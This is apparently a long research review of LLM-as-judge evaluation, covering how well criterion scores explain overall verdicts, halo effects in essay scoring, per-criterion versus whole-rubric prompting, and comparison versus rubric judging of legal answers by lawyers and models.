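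## Five criteria that moved together on Arena-Hard Auto

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) measured how closely judges' overall verdicts follow from their separate scores when judges give both together, as in Soumik's experiment. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. For each question, a judge compares a model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model.

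In a single call, the judge compared the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. For each of the six decisions, it chose one of five labels, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which Feuer and colleagues converted to scores from 1 to 5. The prompt told judges not to mix criteria, so an answer should not be marked down on correctness for being incomplete. It also told them to consider how much each criterion should count for the task before giving the verdict.

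### How much of the verdict the five scores explain

Schematic adherence is the share of the variation in a judge's overall verdicts that its scores on the separate criteria explain. The basic formula is

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $o_i$ is the overall verdict in judgment $i$, $f_{ij}$ is the score on criterion $j$, $\beta_j$ is that criterion's weight, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the scores leave unexplained. This is the weighted sum from the worked example with five qualities instead of two, and with weights estimated from the judge's own verdicts. The quality of the fit is

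$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (o_i - \hat{o}_i)^2}{\sum_i (o_i - \bar{o})^2},$$

where $\hat{o}_i$ is the formula's prediction and $\bar{o}$ is the average verdict. $R^2$ is 1 if the formula predicts every verdict exactly, and 0 if it does no better than guessing the average each time. Feuer and colleagues also fitted a more flexible formula that includes squares and products of the scores, and they based the unexplained share on whichever formula fitted better.

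| Judge | $R^2$, weighted sum | $R^2$, flexible formula | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.74 | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.55 | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.46 | 0.48 | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.37–0.38 | 0.39–0.40 | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.26 | 0.29 | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.07–0.10 | 0.10–0.13 | 87.4–90.5% |

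Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges don't apply the rubric in their prompt. But following the prompt can also produce unexplained variance, because judges are supposed to change the weights from task to task, while the formula fits one set of weights to all tasks. If a judge bases its verdict entirely on one criterion in half the tasks and entirely on a second, unrelated criterion in the rest, the best weighted sum explains only 50% of the variance in its verdicts, even though the judge is following the prompt.

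Missing scores also contribute, because the program recorded a tie whenever it couldn't find a score in the judge's reply. It did this for 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's scores but for 13% to 21% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's in the runs without reasoning. But missing scores can't be the main cause of the DeepSeek result. If a judge's verdicts otherwise followed its scores exactly, losing the criterion scores in a fifth of cases would still leave about 80% of the variance explained.

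### Telling the criteria apart

Scores for different qualities have discriminant validity if they measure different things. Campbell and Fiske's test, described above for The Unjournal's ratings, is one way to check. Feuer and colleagues found little sign of discriminant validity. In their first set of runs, most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, averaged over the four judges.

The rubric's wording explains some of this. It defines correctness to include following the user's instructions on style and formatting, and it states that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness.

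A short calculation shows how little separate information such scores contain. Let $X$ and $Y$ be two scores on a standardised scale, so each has a variance of 1, and let $\rho$ be their correlation. Their sum shows how good an output is in general, and their difference shows whether it is better on one quality than on the other. The variances are

$$\text{Var}(X + Y) = 2 + 2\rho, \qquad \text{Var}(X - Y) = 2 - 2\rho.$$

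These add up to 4, so the difference carries a share of

$$\frac{2 - 2\rho}{4} = \frac{1 - \rho}{2}.$$

That is 50% for unrelated scores, 25% at a correlation of 0.5, and 3.5% at 0.93. Even the 3.5% may be noise, because two scores that measured the same quality would also correlate at 0.93 if 7% of each score's variance were independent random error.

At that correlation, the choice of weights hardly matters either. If a developer scored reports with a weight of 0.2 on rigour and then with 0.8, the two sets of totals would have a correlation of 0.97. The scores would almost never include reports like A and B, which differ sharply on the two qualities.

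The calculation uses ordinary correlation, whereas Feuer and colleagues report rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores. For scores that follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.93 corresponds to an ordinary one of about 0.94. Scores on a five-point scale don't follow a bell curve, so 3.5% is only a rough estimate.

The high correlations are also hard to reconcile with the low $R^2$ values. If the judge that switches between two criteria used criteria that correlate at 0.93, the weighted sum would leave only 3.5% of the variance unexplained, because it would make little difference which criterion the judge used. So if the criteria were that close in single judgments, changing weights can't account for even the 26% left unexplained for GPT-4o-mini. The verdicts may have depended on chance or on something outside the five scores. Or the correlations may describe models'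 average scores instead of single judgments, which the paper doesn't make clear. Averages over 500 questions usually correlate more closely because random errors cancel out.

### What happens in the ratings

Arena-Hard Auto turns the verdicts into wins and losses, counts a strong preference three times as much as a weak one, and fits the Bradley–Terry model to rate each model. When Feuer and colleagues applied the weighted sum to these ratings instead of single judgments, $R^2$ rose to 0.998. They argue that Elo-style ratings give an illusion of stability by hiding the underlying disagreement.

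Averaging alone can produce a figure like that. Suppose the variance in a judge's single verdicts has three parts:

- 20% comes from lasting differences between models, which the five scores capture.
- 54% varies from question to question, and the five scores explain it too.
- 26% is unexplained, as for GPT-4o-mini, and is independent from one question to the next.

Averaging over 500 questions leaves the first part unchanged and divides the other two by 500, so the unexplained part shrinks from 26 to about 0.05. The five scores then explain 99.7% of the variance between models, although the judge is as inconsistent as before.

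A benchmark that only needs to rank models uses averaging partly for this reason. But a developer who uses the same judge to choose between two particular reports doesn't get that benefit. Averaging also doesn't remove the judge's bonus for a confident tone, and if that bonus raises all five scores as well as the verdict, it increases $R^2$.

The small number of models also makes high $R^2$ values easier to reach. The flexible formula has 21 coefficients, and none of the three sets had more than 12 models. If Feuer and colleagues fitted the formula to one set at a time, its $R^2$ of 1.000 was guaranteed whatever the ratings were.

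### Scoring the criteria one at a time

The judge made all six decisions in one call, so each could have influenced the next. Feuer and colleagues therefore had judges assess correctness, conciseness and style in isolation. The ratings changed a lot, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. They take this as evidence that the problems don't come from asking for all the scores at once.

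The test is fairly easy to pass, because the models ranged from OPT-125m, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4, and almost any criterion would put those two in the same order. A stable ranking also doesn't show whether individual judgments on correctness and style became less alike when the judge scored each in a separate call. The changed ratings still matter when outputs have to reach a pass mark.

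### Are good answers good on every criterion?

A defender of the benchmark could reply that the criteria moved together because models that are strong on one tend to be strong on the others. GPT-4 gives more correct and complete answers than OPT-125m, and writes better. Human ratings can be just as closely related. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.94 between correctness and overall helpfulness in HelpSteer2, a dataset of assistant replies with human ratings.

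Raw correlations can't settle this, because a halo effect could produce the same numbers. Two scores might correlate at 0.93 because the qualities do, or the qualities might correlate at only 0.8, with the judge adding the same general impression to both scores. If that impression is unrelated to either quality and has a variance $v$ times that of each, the scores correlate at

$$\frac{0.8 + v}{1 + v},$$

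which is 0.93 when $v$ is about 1.9. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, makes the same point about raw correlations between traits.

Estimating overall quality from the judge's own verdicts doesn't help either. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) did this for answers scored on many criteria and found that the estimate explained 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of criteria. This could be because good answers are good in most respects, but a halo effect would produce the same result, since a general impression that affected every verdict would become part of the estimated quality.

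The mix of answers also affects how closely scores on different criteria move together. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten points. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. A standard measure of how consistently the ten verdicts rise and fall together was 0.522 for the judge and 0.523 for the correct verdicts. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, the measure ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality. Answers from a set of models that includes both OPT-125m and GPT-4 vary a great deal in quality.

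Feuer and colleagues used a related measure, Cronbach's alpha, to assess consistency within each criterion. Zhu points out that comparing judges on one benchmark keeps the mix of answers constant, but that a judge's repeated errors can still raise alpha. Zhu proposes also calculating alpha from correct verdicts and reporting the two values together. Nobody has correct scores for style or completeness on Arena-Hard Auto, so the remaining options are the two tests described earlier for research papers, which are comparing scores with independent human scores and making edits that change a single quality.

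### Earlier tests on older judges

Both approaches predate the Arena-Hard study. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 score news summaries on four qualities in one reply. The correlation between its scores for coherence (how well the sentences fit together) and consistency (whether the facts match the article) was 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts' scores of the same summaries. The experts gave most summaries a 4 or 5 for consistency, which tends to lower the correlation, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

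Stureborg and colleagues attribute the gap to anchoring, the influence of earlier scores on later ones, which is also how *Multi-Crit* explains its results. To check, they had GPT-3.5 score coherence at different points in the sequence. Its agreement with the experts was 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.391 second, 0.359 third and 0.368 fourth. That decline is modest, so anchoring may be only part of the problem.

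In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 good texts, mostly short ones such as summaries, and had GPT-4 make 18 kinds of edit, each meant to damage one quality. Models then scored the original and edited versions on 11 criteria, using a prompt that defined the criterion being scored. The table shows how far the average score GPT-3.5 gave fell, on a five-point scale, for three of these kinds of edit.

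| Edit | Grammar | Simplicity | No contradictions | No unsupported details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.30 | 1.22 | 0.48 |
| A fact that contradicts the source | 2.78 | 2.54 | 3.68 | 3.41 |
| Extra details missing from the source | 0.41 | 1.10 | 1.18 | 2.17 |

A false statement lowered a text's grammar score by 2.78 points, even though false statements can be grammatical. This is much stronger evidence of a halo effect than a high correlation, because each text was compared with its own edited version. The edits may have had unintended effects, but 40 human annotators checked a sample and, given detailed definitions, agreed in 94% of cases about which criteria each edit should affect. The confusion between criteria also depended on the flaw, since extra details hardly lowered the grammar score.

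GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at lowering the scores that should fall, but worse at leaving the others unchanged. Telling the judges to consider only the stated criterion improved the results slightly and inconsistently.

### Evidence from 2026 judges

No one seems to have directly replicated the Arena-Hard analysis with 2026 judges. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) adopts schematic adherence as a measure but cites the 2025 figures.

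The closest test is *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which 21 judges, including 2026 models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared 50,013 pairs of responses. For each of 87 attributes, from factual accuracy to humour, the judges used a separate call to choose which response had more of it, and a second call to choose again with the order reversed. They also gave overall verdicts.

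A weighted sum of a judge's attribute judgments predicted about 82% of its overall verdicts, a figure that isn't comparable with $R^2$. Other results suggest that the verdicts follow a fairly steady standard. When Cao and colleagues estimated a judge's weights from separate halves of the data, the two sets were very similar (a reliability of 0.91 to 0.99). Different judges' weights had an average correlation of only 0.61, so each judge seems to have its own implicit standard.

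The attributes didn't always move together. For one pair of answers about home workouts, 19 judges split 8 to 11 on which was better. All 19 found the second answer more specific, while all 18 that gave a consistent judgment on insight found the first more insightful. Asking which response has more of a quality, instead of which is better on it, may help a judge assess each quality separately.

Cao and colleagues also found that two judges who picked different winners still agreed on 86% of attribute comparisons. However, this figure covers only the roughly 22% of comparisons in which both judges gave a definite answer that stayed the same when the order was reversed. Agreement was lower on some attributes that strongly influenced verdicts, at 66% for the correctness of the final answer and 64% for factual accuracy.

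They then kept the attribute judgments and chose new weights to match reference labels, which were mostly human preferences. On new pairs, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. So the attribute judgments contained useful information that the overall verdicts did not reflect. Some of the gain may come from asking many questions in both orders, since each overall verdict came from a single order.

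Cao and colleagues also tested four judges with just six attributes, which preserved most of the gain. They compared the weighted sum of these attributes with a prompt that named the same six and asked for one verdict. The weighted sum was about two to three points more accurate for three judges, but the two methods were practically equal, at 73.3%, for Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate of the four.

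Judges can agree about an attribute and still be wrong about it. Rao and Callison-Burch had three 2026 models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, score the same outputs one criterion at a time and with the whole rubric at once. They also included a cheaper kind of model that returns only probabilities. With both scoring methods, the judges agreed with one another more than with human raters on all seven datasets with graded scales. On HelpSteer2, with one criterion per call, average agreement was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and the human labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

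## Essay scores given together or one dimension at a time

Examiners have measured halo effects in human markers for decades. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, finished in August 2026, the independent researcher Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli applied their methods to 12 LLM judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba. Sunkavalli preregistered the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data.

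The judges scored 2,377 school essays, with three runs per essay. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and 1,400 were English essays from ASAP, a public collection from a 2012 competition. On the ENEM essays, a judge gave five scores in one reply, with no explanation. Each score covered one competency, such as command of formal Portuguese or quality of argument, and ranged from 0 to 200 in steps of 40. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable partway through and scored only the Portuguese essays.

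### How residual halo works

Since raw correlations alone can't reveal a halo effect, Sunkavalli measured residual halo, the correlation that remains after a statistical model has accounted for how good each essay is, how strict each judge is and how hard each competency is. The model is

$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \delta_d - \rho_r - \tau_k.$$

Here $P_k$ is the probability that judge $j$ gives essay $n$ the score at step $k$ for competency $d$, and $P_{k-1}$ is the probability of the score one step lower. The higher score is more likely when the essay's quality, $\theta_n$, is higher, and less likely when the judge is more severe ($\alpha_j$) or the competency is more difficult ($\delta_d$). The last two terms account for differences between runs and in how hard each step is to reach.

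The fitted model predicts a score for every judge, essay and competency. The rest of the calculation has three steps:

1. Subtract each predicted score from the actual one and put the differences, or residuals, on a common scale.
2. For one judge, correlate the residuals for each pair of competencies across all the essays. Five competencies make ten pairs.
3. Average the ten correlations.

Suppose the model predicts 130 for argument and 110 for grammar, and the judge gives 160 for both, so both residuals are positive. If a judge's residuals usually rise and fall together, its residual halo is high. Strictness alone doesn't raise residual halo, because the prediction already includes the judge's severity.

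The method can't rule out every explanation other than judge error. It gives each essay a single quality, so a judge that scores an essay higher than the other raters do will have positive residuals on all five competencies, even if that judge is right. Real overlap between two competencies can also leave correlated residuals. Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, distinguish "true" halo, which comes from overlap between the criteria, from "illusory" halo, which comes from rater error. They tested a model for detecting raters who treat all criteria as equally hard. It flagged three of 12 markers in one set of German exam essays, but it fitted the data no better than a model without halo.

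### Judges and trained human markers

In the preregistered comparison, the judges' residual halo on the ENEM essays averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Trained human markers who had scored separate traits in two sets of ASAP essays had a residual halo close to zero on one set and 0.26 on the other, or about 0.15 overall. The judges' average exceeded the human average by slightly more than 0.10, the margin Sunkavalli had set in advance. But the judges scored Portuguese essays, while the humans scored English ones on different criteria.

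Sunkavalli later had 11 judges score 350 English essays per set that human markers had also scored, using the same traits, and fitted one statistical model per set to the judges' and humans' scores together. The result went in the opposite direction from the earlier one.

| Residual halo | ASAP set 7 | ASAP set 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges, median | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Judges, range | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.27 to 0.58 |
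| Two human markers | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Sunkavalli finds no credible evidence that the judges show more halo than trained humans, and considers the question open until someone preregisters a comparison on the same essays. Sunkavalli also acknowledges running this check after the first result was known, and might never have run it if the first comparison had favoured the judges.

Residual halo also needs to be interpreted with caution because it depends partly on how many markers the statistical model includes. The human markers' residual halo was between 0.00 and 0.26 when the model included only humans, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when it also included the judges. Some of that rise comes from having more markers in the model. With two markers, each one's overall opinion of an essay makes up half of the essay's estimated quality, so much of that opinion is left out of the residuals.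 Suppose the error in a marker's overall opinion has half the variance of the independent error in each of four trait scores. In a simple additive model, residual halo is then about 0.11 with two such markers and 0.31 with 13.

The same effect applied to judges and humans in the later check, but 11 of the 13 raters were language models. If the models' scores tend to differ from the humans' in the same way, they pull the estimates of essay quality towards the models' scores. The humans' disagreement then affects all their trait scores and is counted as halo. The second comparison may therefore be too favourable to the judges, while the first may have been too harsh on them.

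### A separate call for each competency

Sunkavalli also tested whether separate calls reduce halo. Six of the cheaper judges rescored 125 ENEM essays with one call for each of the five competencies, or 3,750 calls in all. Median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases for five of the six judges. Because the judges and essays stayed the same, this result is easier to interpret than either comparison with humans.

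The test was still small and exploratory, and Sunkavalli added it after the preregistered analyses. Stronger models might show a smaller halo effect, and judges that reason before scoring might respond differently. More importantly, the test measured how independent the scores were, but Sunkavalli doesn't report whether scores from separate calls agreed better with human scores.

Eckes and Jin describe a 2015 study of human markers by Lai and colleagues, which found evidence of less illusory halo when each marker scored only one trait than when one marker scored them all. This separates the scores more than Sunkavalli's method does, because a new call still uses the same judge. A developer could copy it by giving each dimension to a different model. However, Eckes and Jin note that halo can remain even with separate markers if the same feature of an essay, such as fluent prose, influences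 them all in the same way. Language models from different companies may be especially prone to this problem because they often make the same mistakes.

### Separate scores on different scales

The judges in the audit differed most in how severely they marked. On the ENEM essays, which are marked out of 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them. The 219-point gap between the two is about 44 points per competency, more than a full step on the scale. The judges' correlations with the human scores were still similar, between 0.47 and 0.56, because correlation ignores constant differences.

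When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score instead of five competency scores, some judges became stricter and others more lenient, by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores.

If one model scores rigour and another scores usefulness, a 7 from the first may not mean the same as a 7 from the second. As with changes to a prompt's layout, a constant shift in a judge's scores affects pass marks but not rankings, provided the same judges score every report. Subtracting a judge's average error, estimated from 100 essays that humans had scored, reduced the typical error in total scores from 191 points to 160, so most of the error came from disagreement about particular essays.

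### Overall scores and trait scores

Severity also complicates a comparison that appears to favour overall scores. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested five open-weight models on three collections of essays:

- ASAP 2.0 has 24,728 essays by American school students, each with one overall score.
- DREsS has 8,487 essays by learners of English, with scores for content, organisation and language.
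- ELLIPSE has 6,482 essays by learners of English, with scores for six traits, including cohesion and grammar.

A short prompt gave the model only the names of the traits and the scale, while a long prompt added the full scoring guide. Kucia and colleagues measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, and which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. For a model and a human reference, it equals

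$$\kappa = \frac{2r\sigma_h\sigma_m}{\sigma_h^2 + \sigma_m^2 + b^2},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between their scores, $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_m$ are the standard deviations of the human and model scores, and $b$ is the average gap between them. Unlike a correlation, kappa falls when a model is consistently too strict.

The table shows the results for the best model, Llama 3.1 70B. The last two columns show what agreement would be, by estimate, if the model had the same average severity as the humans, calculated from the published figures using the formula with $b$ set to zero.

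| Collection | Short prompt | Long prompt | Short prompt, no severity gap | Long prompt, no severity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0, overall score | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| DREsS, average of three traits | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| ELLIPSE, average of six traits | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

The model agreed with humans best on the overall score, but much of its lower agreement on ELLIPSE came from scoring more harshly than the humans. With the short prompt, it marked grammar about one point lower than they did on a five-point scale, but cohesion only 0.12 points lower. Its agreement with humans on cohesion was 0.57, slightly higher than on the overall ASAP scores with the same kind of prompt.

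The overall and trait scores came from different essays, writers and scales, so the remaining difference doesn't show that overall scores are easier to get right. Human raters also showed limited agreement on ELLIPSE essays. In a sample of 258, Rao and Callison-Burch found an average kappa of 0.50 between each rater and the others.

The long prompt improved agreement on overall scores for all five models, while the short prompt did better for all five on DREsS. On ELLIPSE, two models did better with the short prompt, two did better with the long one, and one did equally well with both. Kucia and colleagues suggest that several long descriptions at once give the model too many competing instructions. For Llama 3.1 70B, though, the long guides seem mainly to have made trait scoring stricter, since the difference between the prompts nearly disappears once the difference in severity is removed.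 A developer who writes detailed descriptions for rigour and usefulness should therefore check the average scores before concluding that the descriptions confused the judge.

### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric

Rao and Callison-Burch ran their three judges, Luna, Gemini and DeepSeek, on nine human-labelled datasets, once with a separate request for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in a single request.

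| | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy with the whole rubric, all data | +1.5 points | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| The same without the ELLIPSE essays | −0.5 | −0.7 | +1.2 |
| Verdicts that differed between the methods | 24.3% | 11.6% | 22.6% |
| Verdicts that differed when the whole-rubric run was repeated | 13.8% | 7.4% | 12.1% |
| Cost of separate requests relative to the whole rubric | 1.82 times | 1.79 times | 1.23 times |

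Neither method was clearly more accurate overall. Only four of the 27 comparisons (three judges on nine datasets) showed a clear difference. When they read the whole rubric, Luna and Gemini each gained about six points on ELLIPSE, but Luna lost 5.3 points on a set of long-form answers and Gemini lost 4.5 on HelpSteer2. In 16 of the other 23 comparisons, the data were precise enough to make a difference of more than five points unlikely. Only the two gains on ELLIPSE remained significant after the main correction for the number of comparisons.

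Less severe scoring probably accounts for part of those gains. Luna's ELLIPSE scores were 1.28 levels too low on average with separate requests and 1.05 too low with the whole rubric. Gemini's gap also narrowed, while DeepSeek's widened slightly and its accuracy didn't improve. Luna's accuracy rose from 13% to 31% on syntax but fell from 45% to 33% on cohesion. Giving the scores together may have pulled them closer to one another, which would help the traits Luna had marked far too harshly and harm the one it had marked most accurately. If so, a halo effect made the scores more accurate overall. Comparing the correlations between Luna's trait scores under each method would show whether this happened.

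The choice of method changed many individual verdicts, even though overall accuracy hardly moved. To measure random variation, Rao and Callison-Burch repeated the whole-rubric requests for about a tenth of the outputs. On those outputs, the two methods disagreed more often than the two whole-rubric runs did, by 9.5 percentage points for Luna, 3.5 for Gemini and 10.3 for DeepSeek. The main runs were eight days apart, so a change to one of the models in that time could have contributed to the disagreement.

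Scoring one dimension at a time took 4.9 times as many requests, but the cost rose by a smaller factor. Most of the cost comes from the judge's output, and the judge has to reason and write about every criterion under either method. OpenAI and DeepSeek's providers also charged less for the instructions repeated in every request.

In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that judges did clearly better with a separate call for each criterion. They tested GPT-4.1 and the older Qwen2.5-32B on yes-or-no criteria for whether a response had followed its instructions. When the judges reasoned before answering, GPT-4.1 scored 82% with separate calls and 70% when given the whole checklist at once, while Qwen scored 77% and 70%. These scores give equal weight to criteria the response met and criteria it failed. The gaps were similar when the judges answered without reasoning.

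Pan and colleagues built the benchmark in a way that makes the advantage of separate calls look larger than it would be in ordinary use. Four models first judged whole checklists, and the benchmark kept only the criteria on which they disagreed, which selects cases where whole-checklist judging is unreliable. Models then re-examined the disputed criteria to produce the reference labels, which matched human judgments in 85% of a sample of 160. The results are good evidence that separate calls can help with difficult criteria, but they don't show how much a typical rubric would gain.

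### More independent scores without more accurate ones

Residual halo is roughly the correlation between the errors in a judge's scores, so anything that makes those errors less alike will lower it, including extra noise. Adding a new random error to every score, independent of the others and with the same variance as the existing error, would lower a residual halo of 0.31 to about 0.16. That is the same reduction as in Sunkavalli's test, but every score would be less accurate. Separate calls might add some noise of this kind, because the judge's random variation is independent in each call.

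Suppose instead that separate calls leave the size of the errors unchanged and only make them more independent. Let each of the five scores have an error variance of $s^2$, and let $r$ be the correlation between the errors. Then

$$\text{error variance of the average} = \frac{s^2(1 + 4r)}{5},$$

$$\text{error variance of the difference between two scores} = 2s^2(1 - r).$$

When $r$ falls from 0.31 to 0.16, the error variance of an essay's average score drops from $0.45s^2$ to $0.33s^2$, because less correlated errors cancel more in an average. The error variance of the difference between two scores rises from $1.38s^2$ to $1.68s^2$, because subtraction removes only the error the scores share, such as an equal bonus for polish, and less of the error is now shared. An essay's total therefore becomes more accurate, but it becomes harder to tell whether the essay is better argued than it is written.

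Separate calls can also make the difference between an essay's scores more accurate, if they stop one quality from affecting the score for another. For example, a judge that lowers a grammar score because of a factual mistake makes grammar and factual accuracy look more alike. Residual halo doesn't separate this error from a general bonus or a lack of noise, so we can't tell from a lower figure which scores have improved.

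Research on human raters has also found that reducing halo does not necessarily improve accuracy. In *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, Borman (1979) had 123 college students rate videotapes of actors doing two jobs. The actors followed scripts written to show particular levels of performance, so Borman could check the ratings against those levels. Training the students to avoid rating errors significantly reduced halo, though unevenly across the two jobs. It did not improve accuracy. The students may have learned to spread out their scores without judging the performances more accurately.

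Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993), in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, called for a moratorium on using halo measures as outcomes in applied research, because true and illusory halo are so hard to separate and the harm from halo is often unclear. A better outcome for judges would be how closely each score agrees with human scores for the same trait. This would be fairly easy to test on the ASAP essays, because two trained markers have already scored their traits and Sunkavalli has collected the judges' trait scores. The main thing missing is a set of scores from separate calls.

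## Legal work judged by rubric and by direct comparison

The strongest evidence for overall comparison comes from legal work. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers judged AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks, sometimes with a rubric and sometimes by picking the better of two answers. Their choices matched the intended order of quality much more closely than their rubric scores did, and making a choice took less than half as long as scoring with a rubric.

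### How the study worked

The tasks came from BigLaw Bench, which the legal AI company Harvey based on lawyers' billable work. The 14 litigation tasks included drafting counter-arguments to a brief, and the 16 transactional tasks included revising a contract clause to favour the client. Eleven of the lawyers worked at two large American firms. Snorkel AI, a company that supplies expert-labelled data, recruited the other 40. Their median experience was ten years.

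Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to each task at three levels: excellent, good and intermediate. The prompt listed six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance) and asked for the same level on all of them. The model wrote 50 versions at each level, so the results did not depend on one unusually good or bad draft.

The researchers constructed the quality levels because they needed a standard that came from neither method. Defining the best answer as the one with the highest rubric score would guarantee that rubrics won, and defining it as the one lawyers preferred would guarantee the same for comparison. The drawback is that the "excellent" answers may not really be better. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience found the differences realistic, but GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent answer to the good one in only 69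 of 100 pairs, and the good one to the intermediate one in only 67.

Each lawyer received the 30 tasks in random order. The software chose a method at random for the first task and then alternated, so nobody used both methods on the same task. On a rubric task, the lawyer scored one answer from each level against Harvey's rubric. On a comparison task, the lawyer picked the better answer in each of the three possible pairs, with no ties allowed. Lawyers could skip tasks outside their expertise but could not avoid a method. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

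### Two measures of the same gap

| | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the higher-level answer in single judgments | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.74 minutes |

The gap between the two methods looks much larger in the correlations than in the win rates, which differ by less than 13 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 6.7 to 18.6). This is mainly because the correlations pool many lawyers' judgments. For each task, Yang and colleagues fitted the Bradley–Terry model to all the preferences and averaged all the rubric scores at each level. They then checked how well each method ordered the three levels. With only three levels, swapping two neighbouring ones lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5.

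Each task had about 17 preferences for each pair of levels. If each preference has a 66.9% chance of favouring the better answer, independently of the others, a majority of 17 will favour it about 93% of the time. If the chance is 54.2%, a majority will favour it only 64% of the time. The real results were similar, with pooled preferences ordering two levels correctly in 91% of cases and pooled rubric scores in 57%.

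In a talk published as Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* (2026), Yang pointed out that even judges who are right 51% of the time would produce a correlation of 1 if enough of their judgments were pooled. For the majority to be right 95% of the time, they would need nearly 7,000 judgments per pair. If a rubric rewards the wrong things, however, averaging more rubric scores still produces the wrong order.

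Like the averages on Arena-Hard Auto, pooling helps rank models but doesn't help choose between two particular outputs. A law firm that asks one lawyer to choose between two drafts should expect the higher-level draft to win about two-thirds of the time.

The short times save money when lawyers are expensive, but they also suggest that the lawyers skimmed. At 250 words a minute, a person reads fewer than 500 words in 1.92 minutes, and in half of the pairs one answer was longer than the other by about 600 words or more. The lawyers had already seen some of the text, because each answer appeared in two of a task's three pairs. Still, slower comparisons matched the intended order somewhat more often (71% against 65%).

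### Results for model judges

All eight model judges that Yang and colleagues tested also recovered the intended order better by direct comparison than by rubric. The table gives win rates for the lawyers and five of the models, leaving out Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.7 Max and GLM-5.2.

| Judge | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
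| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |

Opus 4.8's 89% doesn't show that it judges legal work better than the lawyers do. A program that always picked the longer answer would have scored 99.3%, because the higher-level answer was nearly always longer. An Anthropic judge may also favor the same qualities in an answer as Opus 4.6 does.

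Agreement with the lawyers is a more useful check. GPT-5.4's ordering of the levels had an average correlation with theirs of 0.38 by comparison and 0.20 by rubric. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 0.61 and 0.24. Surprisingly, the smaller model agreed more closely with the lawyers, and surface features may partly explain why. Yang and colleagues predicted preferences from word count, sentence length, headings and similar features, scoring 0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.67 for the lawyers and 0.57 for GPT-5.4 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. The smaller model and the lawyers may have agreed because both preferred longer answers.

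### Why the rubric scores hardly differed

Harvey's rubrics are lists of points specific to each task. The 30 rubrics have between 2 and 26 criteria, with an average of 13. One criterion quoted in Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024) requires an answer to state that a termination fee is $10,000,000. Answers lose points for invented facts, irrelevant material and the wrong tone or length. The score is

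$$\text{answer score} = \frac{\text{points earned} - \text{points deducted}}{\text{positive points available}}.$$

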